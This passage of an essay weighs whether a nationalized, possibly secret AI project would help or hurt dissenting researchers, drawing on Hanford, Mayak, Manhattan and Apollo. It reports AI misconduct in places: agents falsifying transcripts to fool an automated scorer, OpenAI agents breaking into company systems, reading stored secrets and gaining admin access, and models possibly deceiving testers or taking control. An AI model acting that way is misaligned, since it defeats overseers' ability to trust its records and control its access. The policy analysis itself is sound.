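She would also have more powerful people to turn to. A federal employee can take even classified facts to an inspector general, and Congress controls the project's budget. Two nuclear cases suggest that managers of a secret program can heed safety concerns. Angelina Guskova was promoted and received a state prize after she got sick workers at Mayak transferred, and the US Navy's reactor program employed inspectors who could stop work.

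Opponents of nationalization can reply that the AEC withdrew John Gofman's funding even though its officials owned no shares in plutonium. The officials still had a program and a reputation to defend. Hiring contractors would also bring back the financial motive, as Bechtel's $5 million fee did at Hanford. Inspectors general are a weaker check than they appear, since President Trump was able to dismiss about 17 of them in January 2025.

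A national project does not have to be secret, though. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose copying the Apollo moon program, which civilians ran in public. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of the American economy per year, equivalent to $100 billion today, so the public program was funded on a similar scale to the secret one.

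Apollo also had a deadline and a Soviet rival, but when a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, the public heard about it at once and Congress held hearings that year. An AI project that open would give a dissenter the advantages of government employment without most of the dangers of classification. But many supporters of nationalization, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, want it mainly to keep the technology secret from China.

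### The case that it would hurt

The three researchers OpenAI fired could still publish their letter on X, and a congressman said he would demand an explanation from the company. Other AI companies can still hire them. In a classified project, they might face prosecution for publishing the same concerns, and managers could end the researchers' careers in the field by calling the dispute a security matter and getting their clearances revoked.

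Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and his department, which owns the weapons plants, has called for a "new Manhattan Project" on social media. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that wartime secrecy suppressed the dissent of atomic scientists such as Leo Szilard, who drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Szilard objected on moral grounds, not over plant safety, but secrecy kept both kinds of argument from the public.

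Supporters of nationalization can answer that companies keep secrets too, and that some secrets deserve protection, since a leak about a model's ability to design weapons could help someone build them. They can also point out that a researcher who leaves for a rival loses her say over the model that worried her, so her freedom to change jobs protects her career more than it protects the public.

A nationalized AI project could classify the model but publish how it tested the model and what went wrong. That would help, but General Groves received similar advice in 1945, and officials still held back medical studies for fear of lawsuits. A promise of selective secrecy would be more convincing if someone outside the project decided what to classify.

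### Where the comparison breaks down

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions. But AI companies release their models to the public, which nobody does with nuclear weapons, and much of the harm she fears would come later, from people who misuse the models.

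Her objection applies more to bombs than to the plants that made their plutonium. Hanford and Mayak did most of their damage during production, and the July breach, caused mainly by an internal research model, also happened before any release. A plutonium plant is a fair comparison for accidents like that one, but it is much less useful for deciding who should be allowed to use a finished model.

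#### Evidence that lasts

Radioactivity leaves evidence that a plant can't remove. Scientists measured strontium in villagers' teeth decades after the discharges into the Techa, and two researchers with no ties to the AEC found plutonium in the soil outside Rocky Flats.

The best evidence of what an AI system did is usually a record that its developer owns and can delete. The system may also tamper with the record. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined, mostly because agents were testing ways to fool an automated scorer. Hacking victims may have their own logs, but outsiders have nothing to measure if a model deceives its testers and never acts outside the developer's systems. A rule requiring developers to preserve their records therefore matters more for AI than it did for plutonium.

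#### Danger to the project itself

Hanford could keep making plutonium while its radioactive iodine contaminated neighbors' milk, but an AI failure can harm the developer itself. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure, Axios reports. A more capable system might take control of the project or kill the people running it. Managers therefore have a personal reason to listen to warnings, like naval officers who live beside a reactor.

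That reason only works if managers believe the warnings. Even then, they may carry on, as Igor Kurchatov did when he entered the reactor hall at Mayak himself in 1949. Tallarita also suggests that people can accept the possibility of a catastrophe in theory without believing it will really happen. He has worried about superintelligent AI since 2015, but says this has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

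#### Staff who can leave

Mayak could replace the workers who fell ill and use prisoners for some of the worst jobs. Leading AI researchers are scarce, so losing many of them at once would hurt a company or a government. If the staff who signed the July letter refused to work on a particular model, their managers would have to negotiate.

But a shortage of workers can also encourage managers to hide a hazard. Hanford's Army commander, for example, worried that workers would leave if they knew the risks. AI researchers would also lose some bargaining power if AI took over more of their work.

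#### Speed

Most of the radioactivity in the Techa River arrived over about 20 months, so an early warning could have spared people much of their dose. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days, and the company did not know until the worst of the attack was over. A copied model or an AI-designed virus could spread much faster than an official inquiry could proceed.

An AI project needs both slow reviews, which can correct bad policies, and people on duty, because only they can stop an attack that has already begun. An inspector general, for example, has 14 days to decide whether an intelligence employee's urgent concern is credible, while OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to resolve an alert.
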